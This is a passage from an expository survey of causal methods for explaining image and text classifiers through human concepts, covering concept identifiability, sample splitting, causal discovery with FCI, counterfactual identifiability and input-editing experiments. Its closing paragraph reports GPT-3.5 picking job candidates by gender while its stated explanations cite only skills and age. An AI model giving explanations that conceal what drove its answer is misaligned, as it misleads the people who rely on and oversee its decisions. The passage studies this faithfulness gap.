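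Cars and bicycles are correlated, which rules out the first two methods. They usually occupy different pixels, so the third method might work, except where a car hides a bicycle. But a classifier that ignores cars may not encode them at all, and then no method could recover them from its activations.

The guarantees held in artificial images that met the conditions exactly. For images of four bars, each affecting its own pixels, the disjoint method got a perfect score of 1. These images did not meet the independent method's condition on relative sizes, and it scored 0.24. On more complex scenes with correlated concepts, one of the two new methods did best in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the disjoint method scored only between 0.51 and 0.75. For a network trained as a classifier, the case that matters here, the disjoint method scored between 0.39 and 0.44 when concepts were correlated. Leemann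 and colleagues accept that real images rarely meet the conditions strictly.

More recent results rely on variation in the data. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of examples that differ in some unknown set of concepts. These autoencoders provably recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, but they can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Joshi and colleagues add that an ordinary sparse autoencoder finds a set of features that rebuilds the activations well, but good reconstruction doesn't show that the set is unique. Plausible descriptions of the features don't show this either, since automatic scores for such descriptions can be high even for random structure.

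*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) gives a general account of what such variation can establish. Suppose we have street images from several cities, with cars and bicycles more common in some cities than in others, and two models with different concepts both reproduce the images from every city. Yi and colleagues prove that some transformation turns one model's concepts into the other's, and that it preserves how much more common each combination of concept values is in one city than in another. If the only transformations that preserve this and stay within the kind of model we have assumed are harmless ones, such as reordering the concepts, then the concepts are unique apart from those changes.

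The theorem assumes that every combination of concept values is possible in every city, that concepts produce images in the same way everywhere, and that different distributions of concepts never produce the same distribution of images. We can't confirm these assumptions just by checking that a model fits. The theorem is about the process that generated the data, but a classifier trained on the images may use other features.

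### Finding and testing concepts on the same images

Even a method that can find the right concepts may pick up accidents of the sample. Suppose we toss a coin for each of 100 images to decide whether to mark it, repeat this 1,000 times, and keep the set of marks that best matches the model's labels as our "concept". If half of the labels are "bicycle", the share of "bicycle" labels among the marked images will typically differ by about 0.3 from the share among the rest. Because the marks are random, we should expect a difference of 0 on new images.

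Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, analyse this problem for social scientists, who often read a collection of texts to decide on categories and then use the same texts to estimate effects. Apart from overfitting, they describe a problem with the definition of the effect itself. In their example, four people take part in an experiment and write about politics:

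| | Topic if treated | Topic if not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
| Persons 3 and 4 | Polarization | Immigration |

If persons 1 and 2 happen to receive the treatment, the researchers see texts about morals and immigration and create two categories. If persons 1 and 3 receive it instead, the researchers see all four topics and create four categories. The random assignment determines what the researchers measure, so there is no fixed quantity for them to estimate.

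Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the sample:

1. Divide the texts at random, by default in half, and set one half aside before any analysis.
2. Use the other half to find categories, revising them as often as necessary.
3. Check that the categories fit their names, then fix the rules for assigning texts to them.
4. Apply the rules to the texts set aside and estimate the effect, once.
5. Check that the categories still fit their names in these texts, without changing the rules.

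The main drawback of splitting the data is that each step has less of it. A different split may also suggest different categories, although the effect of each is then well defined. Having less data per step is less of a problem when anyone can run the model on new images, at least if a program rather than a person extracts the concepts.

Splitting the sample doesn't help if both halves lack something important. In one of the robot experiments, the training images showed only six of the ten foot shapes, and Skirzyński and colleagues listed only those six. Even after they had corrected every listed concept, a bottleneck model correctly classified 77% of the robots with unlisted feet and 92% of the others.

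Extracting the concept from the output we want to explain also causes problems. Suppose an annotator sees the classifier's label before deciding whether a blurred shape is a bicycle, and tends to go along with it. The annotator's marks will match the labels in both halves of the data, because the labels influenced the marks. We can prevent this by hiding the model's output from the person or program that extracts the concept.

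Egami and colleagues need a further assumption when the text is the cause rather than the outcome. Suppose readers rate political candidates after reading randomly assigned biographies, some of which mention military service. The experiment randomises whole biographies, so those that mention military service may also differ in other ways, such as describing older candidates. To attribute the difference in ratings to military service, we must assume that the unmeasured features either don't vary with it or don't affect the ratings. We need the same assumption when a model reads the biographies, even if the concept is accurate and we found it in a separate sample.

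## What can concept labels and recorded predictions reveal without an experiment?

An auditor may have only a table that lists each image's annotated concepts and predicted label, perhaps because the company that owns the model doesn't let outsiders run it. The auditor can then study only the concepts that someone chose to record.

Suppose the table for the 100 street images records only cars and predicted labels, not bicycles, so there is nothing to adjust for. The label is "bicycle" for 45 of the 50 images with a car and for 5 of the 50 without one. We don't know what labels the 50 images without a car would get if they had one. Anywhere from 0 to 50 of them might be labeled "bicycle", so with a car in every image the total would be between 45 and 95. By the same reasoning, the total would be between 5 and 55 with no cars. The effect of a car on the proportion of images labeled "bicycle"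 is therefore between −0.1 and 0.9.

For a yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no label, this range is always exactly 1 wide and includes 0, however many images there are. Records of one concept and the predicted label therefore can't prove that the concept affects the prediction unless we add an assumption about what else differs between the images. Recording more concepts sometimes helps, because the pattern of which concepts are independent of each other can rule out some explanations.

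### Learning a graph that allows for hidden causes

Sani and colleagues look for such patterns with an algorithm called FCI, short for "fast causal inference". It takes the table of concepts and predictions and returns a causal graph, without assuming that the table includes every common cause. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Draw a line between every two variables, including the prediction Ŷ.
2. Delete the line between two variables if they are independent, either in the whole table or among images that agree on some of the other variables. Remember which variables had to agree.
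3. Find cases where A and D each have a line to B but not to each other. If B was not among the variables that had to agree for A and D to be independent, then B causes neither of them, and both lines get an arrowhead pointing at B.
4. Forbid any arrow from Ŷ to a concept, because the model's output can't change what the image shows.
5. Work out what else follows from these arrowheads, and put a circle at every end of a line that remains undecided.

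The lines that end at the prediction have the following meanings:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Concept → Ŷ | The concept is a cause of the prediction |
| Concept ○→ Ŷ | The concept is a possible cause, but a hidden common cause could also explain the association |
| Concept ↔ Ŷ | The concept is not a cause, and something hidden affects both |
| No line | The concept has no direct effect, though it may act through other listed concepts |

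A simulation shows how the algorithm can detect a cause that is missing from the table. Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 black-and-white images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles, and a yes-or-no response to each. Only vertical bars and circles affect the response. Under the simulation's equations, the probability of a yes is 38% with neither shape, 78% with a circle alone, 88% with a vertical bar alone and 98% with both.

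The other two shapes are correlated with the response but don't affect it. Rectangles appear in 70% of the images with a circle and in 59% of those without one. Vertical bars are half as common in images with a horizontal bar as in the others, so the response occurs for 69% of the images with a horizontal bar and 81% of those without.

A network trained on the pixels predicted the response correctly for 81% of 2,000 new images, about the best any predictor could do given how random the responses are. Sani and colleagues then removed circles from the list of concepts, as if the annotators had overlooked them, and ran FCI on the remaining three shapes and the network's predictions.

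The algorithm classified vertical bars as a possible cause. It drew no line between horizontal bars and the prediction, and it drew a double-headed arrow between rectangles and the prediction, which means that something hidden affects both. Among images that agree on vertical bars, horizontal bars are not associated with the prediction. But horizontal bars make rectangles more likely, so if rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would be associated with it too. Rectangles are therefore not a cause. They remain associated with the prediction whichever of the other listed shapes we hold fixed, so the association must come from something unlisted, which here is the missing circle.

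The adjustment formula could not have done this. Adjusting for the two kinds of bar would have left an apparent effect of rectangles, with no warning that it was spurious. But the algorithm detected the problem only because horizontal bars happened to influence rectangles in this example. Otherwise, it could only have called rectangles a possible cause. The algorithm also couldn't establish vertical bars as a definite cause. Sani and colleagues note that this depends on the pattern of associations, and that a somewhat different process could have produced a definite arrow.

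### Birds and chest X-rays

For a test on real photographs, Sani and colleagues sorted bird species into nine groups, such as gulls, sparrows and woodpeckers, and kept 3,538 images so that the groups were roughly equal in size. A network identified the group correctly for 86.6% of the test images. The researchers condensed the 312 yes-or-no annotations into 26 attributes. For example, they combined four annotations for a solid, spotted, striped or multi-coloured back into "back pattern".

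They then drew 40 random resamples of the data and ran FCI on each. The share of runs in which an attribute came out as a possible cause serves as a rough measure of confidence:

| Attribute | Runs in which it was a possible cause |
|---|---|
| Size | 33 of 40 |
| Bill length, bill shape | 25 of 40 each |
| Eye colour | 23 of 40 |
| Each of the other 22 attributes | 21 of 40 |

Sani and colleagues point out that size, bill and eye colour are intuitively useful for telling birds apart. But in the last row of the table, leg colour, wing pattern and 20 other attributes all reach exactly 21, which is unlikely to be chance. More likely, about half of the runs gave the same result for nearly every attribute, in which case the algorithm wasn't distinguishing between them.

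This would not be surprising, since a bird's species influences all of its visible traits. It may also influence things that nobody listed, such as the water behind a gull. If the network responded to the water, every typical trait of gulls would be associated with the label "gull". The algorithm could discover that the traits were not responsible only if it found an independence like the one between horizontal bars and the prediction. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis that allows for any hidden cause may support only weak or negative conclusions. They suggest adding background knowledge, for instance that certain traits can't cause each other.

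The search settings also affect which lines remain. Sani and colleagues kept a line only if an association that strong would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times, so the algorithm may have deleted the line of a weak but real cause. To save computing time, they also held at most four attributes fixed at once, so a line stays between two variables that become independent only when five others are held fixed.

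The selection of images causes a different problem in a study of 239 chest X-rays. The network detects pneumonia, and the concepts are seven other findings, such as fluid in the lung. The researchers took the images without pneumonia from those labeled "no findings", so none of these images shows any of the seven. Suppose some of the pneumonia patients also have an enlarged heart, and the network ignores it. An enlarged heart will still be associated with the prediction "pneumonia", because everyone in the table who has one also has pneumonia. The table contains no patients with an enlarged heart but no pneumonia, whose predictions could show that the network ignores it. Positivity therefore fails, and an arrow from one of these findings to the prediction is weak evidence that the finding affects the prediction.

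Sani and colleagues conclude that their method can separate possible causes of a prediction from concepts that are associated with it only because of a hidden factor. The simulation supports this, but the real images support it much less. They concede that they can't check the graphs for real images, because nobody knows the correct graphs. One could check an arrow by altering an X-ray to show fluid realistically and rerunning the network, but this would be an experiment.

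### When independence is misleading

FCI assumes **faithfulness**, which means it treats every independence in the table as a sign that an arrow is missing. This assumption can fail even with unlimited data, as in the earlier example of a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. Neither concept is associated with the output on its own, so the algorithm deletes the lines connecting them to the output in its first round of tests and reports that neither is a cause.

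Another risk is that a program may extract two concepts that carry the same information. Suppose a classifier responds only to bicycles, and the table has columns for "bicycle" and "bicycle wheels" that always agree. Among images with the same entry for wheels, the entry for bicycles never varies, so it adds no information about the label, and the algorithm deletes the line between "bicycle" and the label. It deletes the line between "bicycle wheels" and the label for the same reason, so the graph shows no cause of the label.

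Sani and colleagues exclude concepts that determine each other, and they recommend that a person review the list first. But all the entries a program computes from an image are functions of the same pixels, as is the prediction, and related phrases may get almost identical scores. If the prediction always matches one of the concepts, as it does for the first bicycle classifier, then cars and bicycles are independent among images with the same predicted label. An algorithm that makes this comparison will delete the line between them, even though their correlation is 0.8. The analyst can prevent this by not letting the algorithm hold the prediction fixed when it compares two concepts.

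Some randomness is therefore necessary. The method assumes that the prediction is approximately a function of the listed concepts and that the remaining variation behaves like noise. This variation comes from everything else in the image, and it is a problem only if it is related to the listed concepts. It then acts as a hidden common cause, which FCI allows for but can't always detect.

Noise in the concepts is more harmful. With the bicycle detector that is right 90% of the time, cars remain associated with the label among images the detector marks the same way. FCI would therefore keep the line between cars and the label, and report cars as a possible cause even though the classifier ignores them. That result is correct only because it calls cars a possible cause, so it doesn't show whether the classifier uses them.

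### Why people still chose the concepts

Since annotation is expensive, Sani and colleagues looked for a way to extract concepts automatically. None of the methods they considered was suitable:

- The image-editing program by Chalupka and colleagues makes changes that people may not be able to name, so it provides no label that they could apply to other photographs.
- An object-detection network can name what it finds, but somebody has to train it on images with a fixed set of categories, such as aeroplanes, birds and boats. This moves the work of annotation elsewhere.
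- Autoencoders and related methods need no categories. In medical imaging, they have produced compact summaries that help with classification, but a doctor may not recognise anything in them.

Sani and colleagues see a general trade-off between letting the data determine the features and keeping the features interpretable to people. They add that human judgement may even be desirable in an audit, where auditors usually have particular concepts in mind, such as skin colour.

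The objection to object detectors is weaker now that vision-language models can check an image for almost any concept an analyst can put into words. This makes long lists of concepts practical, and a longer list leaves fewer concepts unmeasured. But the analyst still has to think of each concept, and Debole and colleagues found that the models' labels can differ considerably from those of experts.

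### Recovering an unlisted concept from the pixels

Even if bicycles are missing from the table, they are still visible in the images, so a program might be able to find whatever the annotators left out and adjust for it.

One tempting way to do this is to compute additional features from the image, remove any overlap with the listed concepts, and add the result to an equation for the prediction. The street images show why this fails. Let C be 1 if there is a car and B be 1 if there is a bicycle. The best linear guess of B from C is 0.1 + 0.8·C, so the part of the bicycle record that is uncorrelated with cars is r = B − 0.1 − 0.8·C. Since the label of the first classifier is simply B, we get

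Ŷ = 0.1 + 0.8·C + r.

This equation reproduces all 100 labels exactly but still gives cars a coefficient of 0.8, when their true effect is 0. In a linear equation, adding features that are uncorrelated with the listed concepts improves the fit but never changes the coefficients of those concepts, so the bias remains. To remove the bias, the added feature must be correlated with cars, as B itself is.

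*Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* (2026) describes a more ambitious method, UnCoVAEr, for handling factors that nobody annotated but that leave visible traces in the image and influence both the listed concepts and the outcome. Like the generator that Goyal and colleagues used, UnCoVAEr is a variational autoencoder. It learns a code for each image, using the listed concepts and the outcome as additional information, and aims to capture enough of the hidden factors for the adjustment formula to work. The paper proves that the method achieves this under assumptions it describes as standard. On benchmarks of handwritten digits and celebrity photographs, UnCoVAEr's estimates of concept effects were less biased than those of several other methods. Measuring this bias requires knowing the true effect, which the auditor of an unfamiliar classifier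 doesn't know.

An earlier model of this type, the causal effect variational autoencoder, also had theoretical support, but *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) found that it worked reliably only in some simple scenarios. It estimated effects incorrectly when the researchers misspecified the hidden variable or when the data had a complex distribution. Photographs have complex distributions, and an analyst who doesn't know what is missing from the table can easily misspecify the hidden variable.

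Unlike UnCoVAEr, *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) concludes that the hidden factor can't be recovered. Under the paper's assumptions, observational data determine neither the hidden factor nor how common its values are. In one experiment, the researchers planted a hidden factor with a known distribution, and both methods they tested learned a different distribution. Their method, CAUVADE, therefore tries many distributions that are compatible with the data and generates a variety of images that might result from an intervention.

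The two papers make different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. An auditor needs to know whether the stronger assumptions hold for the images in question, and a good fit to those images can't establish that.

The code also has to leave out the car and its consequences. If it records the car itself, adjusting for it leaves nothing to compare, just as adjusting for the whole image does. If it records a consequence of the car, such as its shadow, adjusting for it can remove part of the real effect, as adjusting for bicycles did when cars brought bicycles with them. A program given only the information that "car" is on the list may treat the shadow as another unlisted factor that goes with cars.

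### What the prediction would have been for one photograph

So far we have looked for average effects. Explaining a single prediction requires answering a counterfactual question, such as whether the model would still have called this man attractive if he had not been smiling. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, ask when recorded data are enough to answer such questions.

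As in the framework of Bjøru and colleagues, the concepts can influence each other and, together with unnamed factors, produce the image. Hwang and colleagues distinguish models by what the prediction uses: a black box uses the image, a standard concept-based model uses all the listed concepts, and a more general kind uses a chosen subset. They call a class of models **causally interpretable** for a question if any two members that agree on all recorded data also imply the same answer to it. In this report's terms, the counterfactual must be identifiable. "Recorded data" means the joint distribution of concepts, images and predictions, so the definition assumes an unlimited number of images.

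Their main example has three concepts: gender, smiling and high cheekbones. Smiling can make a person's cheekbones look high. The predictor outputs "attractive" if the person is smiling, has high cheekbones, or both. The photograph in the example shows a smiling man with high cheekbones. If he had not smiled, the label would have depended on his cheekbones alone, so we need to know whether they would still have looked high.

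Hwang and colleagues give two sets of equations for the cheekbones. In the first, two independent random draws decide whether a person's cheekbones look high when smiling (probability 0.6) and when not smiling (0.3). In the second, 60% of people have suitable cheekbones, which always look high when they smile and, for half of these people, also when they don't. Out of 100 people, we get:

| When the cheekbones look high | First equations | Second equations |
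|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 18 | 30 |
| Only when smiling | 42 | 30 |
| Only when not smiling | 12 | 0 |
| Never | 28 | 40 |

In both columns, 60 people have high cheekbones when they smile and 30 have them when they don't. Each person is recorded either smiling or not smiling, never both, so the records can't show which column is right.

The man in the photograph is smiling and has high cheekbones, so he belongs to one of the first two rows. The probability that his cheekbones would look high without the smile is 18/60 = 0.3 under the first equations and 30/60 = 0.5 under the second. These are also the probabilities that the predictor would still have called him attractive.

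The average effect of smiling is 0.7 in both cases. If all 100 people smiled, the predictor would call all of them attractive, and if none did, it would call only the 30 with high cheekbones attractive. The records determine this average because, in both sets of equations, smiling and cheekbones have no hidden common cause. The records don't determine what label a particular person would have received if their smiling had been different.

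The first row can still contain only 0 to 30 people without changing the totals, so the probability for this man lies between 0 and 0.5. No amount of recorded data can give the exact value without a further assumption. One plausible assumption is that smiling never makes cheekbones look lower, in which case the third row is empty and the probability is 0.5.

### Which concepts the predictor may use

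Hwang and colleagues prove a criterion for when a question about changing concepts has a unique answer. Let T be the concepts that the predictor uses and W the concepts that the question changes. The answer is unique if and only if every concept in T either belongs to W or is unaffected by W. For example, a question about changing smiling has a unique answer if the predictor uses smiling and gender, because smiling doesn't change a person's gender. The answer is no longer unique if the predictor also uses cheekbones, which smiling does affect. To apply the criterion here, the analyst needs to know what smiling affects, but not the rest of the causal graph.

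If the criterion holds, there is a formula for the answer. With smiling S and gender F, the probability that the predictor would output "attractive" for image x if the person were not smiling is

P(Ŷ = 1 had S been 0 | x) = Σ_f P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, F = f) · P(F = f | x).

We can estimate the person's gender from the image, set smiling to 0 and compute the expected label. Suppose the predictor outputs 1 ("attractive") for anyone who is smiling or a woman and 0 for everyone else, and a program gives a probability of 0.9 that the photograph shows a man. With smiling set to 0, the label is 0 for a man and 1 for a woman, so the expected label is 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

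The criterion also implies a trade-off between how many concepts the predictor uses and how many questions have a unique answer. For any set of questions, there is exactly one largest set of concepts that the predictor can use while each question still has a unique answer. For example, age and hair colour can be added to the predictor without losing the question about smiling, as long as smiling doesn't affect them.

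Hwang and colleagues tested this on 60,000 artificial images of coloured digits, some with a bar at the top. High and low digits tended to differ in colour, and whether the digit was high or low influenced whether there was a bar. The most accurate predictor used all three concepts, but estimates of how its output would change with a different digit were badly wrong, because changing the digit can also add or remove the bar. A predictor that didn't use the bar was less accurate, but the estimates for it were correct. Estimates for a change in colour, which doesn't affect the other concepts, were correct for every predictor.

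Hwang and colleagues also trained predictors of attractiveness on celebrity photographs, assuming that smiling affects only the cheekbones and whether the mouth is open. For a predictor that used just smiling and gender, adding a smile always raised the predicted attractiveness. With cheekbones and open mouths included, the estimates often showed no increase. They regard the first result as agreeing with common sense. But the first predictor was linear, so a smile had to change the score in the same direction for everyone. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the explanation is right, and the true counterfactuals for these photographs are unknown.

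The trade-off is less severe for direct effects. We can ask about changing several concepts at once, and the criterion always holds if we specify a value for every concept the predictor uses. For example, we can ask what the label would have been if the man had not smiled but his cheekbones had still looked high. The predictor would still have called him attractive. The smiling example is difficult only because we let the smile change the cheekbones as well.

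### Why black boxes fail the test

Hwang and colleagues prove that, for a predictor that works from the image itself, concept labels and recorded predictions cannot uniquely determine how the predicted label would respond to a change in any of the concepts, however the concepts are related. In their example, a hidden factor always accompanies smiling and also influences the image directly. One black-box predictor effectively responds to the smile and another to the other traces of the hidden factor, so both give the same labels for all recorded images. If a smiling man whom both label attractive had not been smiling, the first would no longer have labeled him attractive, but the second still would.

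The model f is a fixed program, and anyone who has it can run it on any picture. The uncertainty in the proof is about which picture would have resulted if the man had not smiled, not about what f would predict for a given picture. His eyes might have looked different too, or the photographer might have waited for another moment. If we had a photograph of him taken a second later with a straight face, we could run the model on it and get an answer. The result is therefore about our knowledge of how concepts shape images, and it applies to an auditor who has only records. It doesn't rule out experiments with new or edited images, though these depend on getting the picture right.

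The positive results are limited because, in the theorem, the arrow to the prediction starts from the real feature, such as whether the man is actually smiling. A working concept-based model receives a photograph and extracts the concepts from it, so the actual order is C → X → Ĉ → Ŷ. Hwang and colleagues note that a predictor that uses the image in any way fails the criterion, because every concept affects the image. Taken literally, this includes a predictor that uses concepts extracted from the image. Such a predictor avoids this failure only if the extracted concepts always agree with the real ones.

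Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes accurate extraction, and that errors carry over into the answer. These errors can also bring back what the criterion was meant to exclude. Suppose we leave cheekbones off the list so that questions about smiling have a unique answer. If the program that detects smiles partly relies on cheekbones, the prediction still depends on them. Or suppose the program that detects gender is more likely to classify a man as a woman when he smiles. The formula keeps the gender detected in the original photograph, but the program might have detected a different gender in a photograph of the same man without the smile.

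In both cases, the formula still correctly describes what happens when someone overwrites the entry for smiling inside the model and leaves the other entries alone. Whether the man's own smile would have had the same effect depends on how the program responds to faces, which we can't learn from the list of concepts.

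## Does editing the input measure a concept's effect?

Anyone who can run the model can create the pictures missing from the records. In one of the street collections, every street with a car also had a bicycle, so the labels could equally have come from a classifier that responds only to bicycles or from one that responds to bicycles or cars. To find out which we have, we can paste a car into each of the 50 empty streets and run the classifier again. All 50 labels will change if it also responds to cars, and none will if it responds only to bicycles.

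In general, we take n inputs, copy each one with the concept changed, run the model on both versions and average the difference. If xᵢ′ is the edited copy of xᵢ, then

estimated effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)].

Busy streets may have more cars and more bicycles, but this doesn't distort the comparison because both pictures in a pair show the same street with the same bicycles. We can test a fixed model on both pictures because seeing the first doesn't affect its output on the second, whereas a medical trial can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment.

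The experiment always measures the effect of the edit. This is also the effect of the concept if three assumptions hold:

- **The edit changes the intended concept.** If a fifth of the pasted cars are unrecognisable and do nothing, a true effect of 0.5 will look like 0.4.
- **The edit changes nothing else that matters to the model.** If pasting leaves a visible seam, and seams raise the "bicycle" score by 0.1, a classifier that ignores cars will seem to respond to them.
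- **The edited input is one on which we can fairly judge the model.** The model has a definite output for a car floating above the rooftops, but we learn little from it about ordinary streets.

We also have to state which cars we add, since red and white cars may have opposite effects.

### Ageing a face

Bjøru and colleagues combine three programs. A causal model of the concepts works out what else would change, a generator draws the new image, and the classifier labels it. If W stands for the leftover factors, meaning everything in the image that the named concepts don't cover, the image is X = g(C, W) and the label is Ŷ = f(X). For a single photograph, the calculation goes as follows:

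1. Work out the concepts and the leftover factors from the photograph.
2. Set one concept to a new value, and use the causal model to find how likely each combination of the concepts it affects would then be.
3. Keep W as it is and generate an image for each combination.
4. Run the classifier on these images and add up the probabilities of the combinations that get the other label.

The result is the **probability of sufficiency**, the probability that changing the concept would have been enough to change the label:

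P(Ŷ would be ŷ′ if C were set to c′ | this photograph, where C = c and Ŷ = ŷ).

The 0.121 for the woman the age classifier labelled "young" is a probability of this kind. It is the combined probability of the older versions of her with grey hair, glasses or both.

For a group of photographs, we average the results to get the probability of sufficiency. This differs from the average effect because we count only changes away from the original label. Suppose an edit changes 10 of 50 "young" labels to "old" and 10 of 50 "old" labels to "young". The changes cancel, so the average effect is 0, but the probability of sufficiency is 0.2 in each direction.

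Besides assuming that W is independent of the named concepts, Bjøru and colleagues assume that no hidden cause affects two concepts at once. This second assumption would fail if, for example, poor health made both grey hair and glasses more likely at any age. Age and gender are correlated in their photographs, but they attribute this to how the photographs were selected and treat the two as independent. They used a language model to set the direction of the arrows between concepts. One arrow runs from gender to smiling, which they concede may not be a true causal process. Because grey hair is rare in the photographs, their equations also imply that about three quarters of people never go grey.

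They tried the framework on classifiers that were right more than 80% of the time. For people whom the age classifier labelled "young", they obtained these results:

| Change | Probability that the label becomes "old" |
|---|---|
| Adding grey hair | 0.318 |
| Adding glasses | 0.002 |
| Removing make-up | 0.000 |
| Making the person old | 0.972 |

Grey hair changed the label for 58% of the men and 18% of the women. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that such a result could prompt a search for bias in the classifier. But they acknowledge that the generated images with grey hair were of poorer quality, presumably because the generator had few examples to learn from. The poorer quality may have contributed to the result, so we don't know how much of the 0.318 is due to the hair.

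They also admit to a more basic shortcut, using the whole original image as W. W should contain only what the named concepts leave out, such as the background. The original image shows the old concept values, so W is not independent of the concepts. They rely on the generator to remove every trace of the old values. They checked this by looking at some of the images, but a classifier may respond to traces that people don't notice.

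The generator also represents age only as young or old. If we add a smile to someone who is nearly old and leave the age set to "young", the generator may also make the person look younger. That may change the predicted label, and we would wrongly attribute the change to the smile. Bjøru and colleagues assume that this effect is negligible in their examples but expect it to matter more generally. We could measure it by having the generator redraw each photograph with all concepts unchanged and counting how many labels change.

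One of their results for the attractiveness classifier shows why such a control would be useful. Among young women labelled "not attractive", adding stubble changed the label to "attractive" with a probability of 0.139. The classifier may really respond to stubble this way. But the generator must have seen few women with stubble, if any, so it may have changed something else in the edited faces.

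### Rewriting restaurant reviews

If the input is text, people can make the edits themselves. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Each edit made the review positive, negative or silent about the food, service, ambiance or noise level, and was supposed to leave the rest unchanged. For example, a review that praised the lobster and the decor but complained about the waiter might be edited to complain about the lobster too.

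Five workers then judged each text without relying on the editor's word. In 99% of the edits, most of them saw the intended value. They also gave each review one to five stars, so we can compare an aspect's effect on the language model BERT, trained to predict the stars, with its effect on human ratings:

| Aspect changed from bad to good | Change in BERT's rating | Change in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
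| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Service and ambiance affected the model's ratings over a third more than they affected people's, so the human ratings would have been a poor guide to what the model relied on. Abraham and colleagues nevertheless consider the two columns well aligned.

The collection's main purpose was to test explanation methods that had no access to the edited reviews. Most of them, including TCAV, did worse than a simple baseline that finds a different review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's predictions for the two reviews.

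Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) then used a language model to do the editing. According to *LIBERTy*, they argued that a faithful explanation must at least rank concepts in the order of their actual effects. Approximate edits can be good enough to produce the right ranking. If the true effects of two concepts are 0.6 and 0.2, and each estimate is off by less than 0.2, the larger effect will still come first. However, a larger error in only one of the estimates can reverse the order.

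Of the explanations Gat and colleagues tested on the restaurant reviews, those based on the language model's edits were the best. *LIBERTy* objects that this shows only that language models edit short texts much as people do. Feeding the model a rewritten review is an intervention on its input, and the change in its output is an effect of that edit, so *LIBERTy* goes too far when it concludes that human edits don't test causal effects at all. But we don't know whether a diner who had disliked the lobster would have written that review.

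### Texts with known counterfactuals

*LIBERTy* removes this uncertainty by generating the original texts as well. The researchers wrote a structural causal model for each of three tasks and used it like this:

1. Draw random noise for each concept and compute the concepts' values from the equations.
2. Draw a persona, such as a few facts about the writer's hobbies or career, and a template for the structure of the text.
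3. Have the language model GPT-4o write a text from the concepts, persona and template, with its randomness switched off.
4. To create the counterfactual, change one concept, keep all the noise, the persona and the template, recompute the other concepts, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

One of the tasks is to predict from an interview whether a nurse has experienced violence at work. The equation for the nurse's department is

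department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise,

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Here gender is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and race is 1 for a Hispanic nurse. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry. If the noise is 0.3, a Hispanic woman gets 1.1 and works in intensive care. If we change her gender and keep the noise, the result is 1.6, so the man in the counterfactual interview works in psychiatry.

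In the other two tasks, a model detects a disease from a medical forum post or rates a job applicant from a personal statement. There are 3,247 pairs of texts in all, averaging over 300 words. The researchers fine-tuned three models, DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5, on 1,500 texts per task. They also tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 without training them on these texts.

They compared eight explanation methods. One had another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edit the text. Five looked for existing texts that had the new concept value and were otherwise similar, which is called **matching**. An erasure method removed the concept from the model's activations, and the eighth method, a combination of TCAV and Shapley values, gave only overall rankings of concepts. The other seven had the following average scores:

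| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct order (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with DeBERTa, fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general model of sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with DeBERTa, not fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Editing with Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
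| Erasure (disease task and fine-tuned models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The last column shows how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes raises a label's probability more. Guessing would give about 0.5 if ties were rare, so Gemini's edits were no better than guessing at ranking the changes.

The researchers attribute this to Gemini's edits following its own assumptions about how concepts are connected, not the equations. This is plausible, because nobody could guess the equation for a nurse's department, whereas matching uses texts that the equations produced. But it also limits what the comparison shows about editing, because the reference values are total effects. If Gemini changed the nurse's gender but not the department, it could measure the direct effect correctly and still get a bad score.

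The researchers tried four sets of instructions for Gemini on the job applications. They say the best set told Gemini which concepts the change may affect and which to keep fixed, and they used it in the main experiments. But in their figures, telling Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed worked better, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and the correct order in 58% of comparisons instead of 54%. These differences are too small to explain the gap between editing and the best matching method.

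That method's average makes it look somewhat better than it is. Its error was 0.16 in explaining the fine-tuned DeBERTa, but 0.48 in explaining GPT-4o. The method measures similarity with another DeBERTa model fine-tuned for the same task. This model is nearly a copy of the DeBERTa under study, so texts that it rates as similar will usually get similar predictions from the DeBERTa under study.

When GPT-4o rated job applicants, the three concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. The top three from the best matching method included age instead of race, and the top three from Gemini's edits included socioeconomic status instead of race. An auditor who used either method to decide what to investigate might have overlooked race.

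The researchers also added up how much the probabilities of all the labels changed, on a scale from 0 to 2, and found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 were less sensitive to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models. They suspect that safety training is the reason. The evidence for that explanation is mixed, because in the interviews with nurses, race changed GPT-4o's predictions by 0.724, more than any other model's and more than the 0.484 that the equations imply. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 also weren't trained on these texts, so they couldn't have learned the invented effects.

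### Do stated reasons match the effects?

Editing the input can test the reasons a language model gives for its answer. In an example from *Walk the Talk?*, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it picked the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender.

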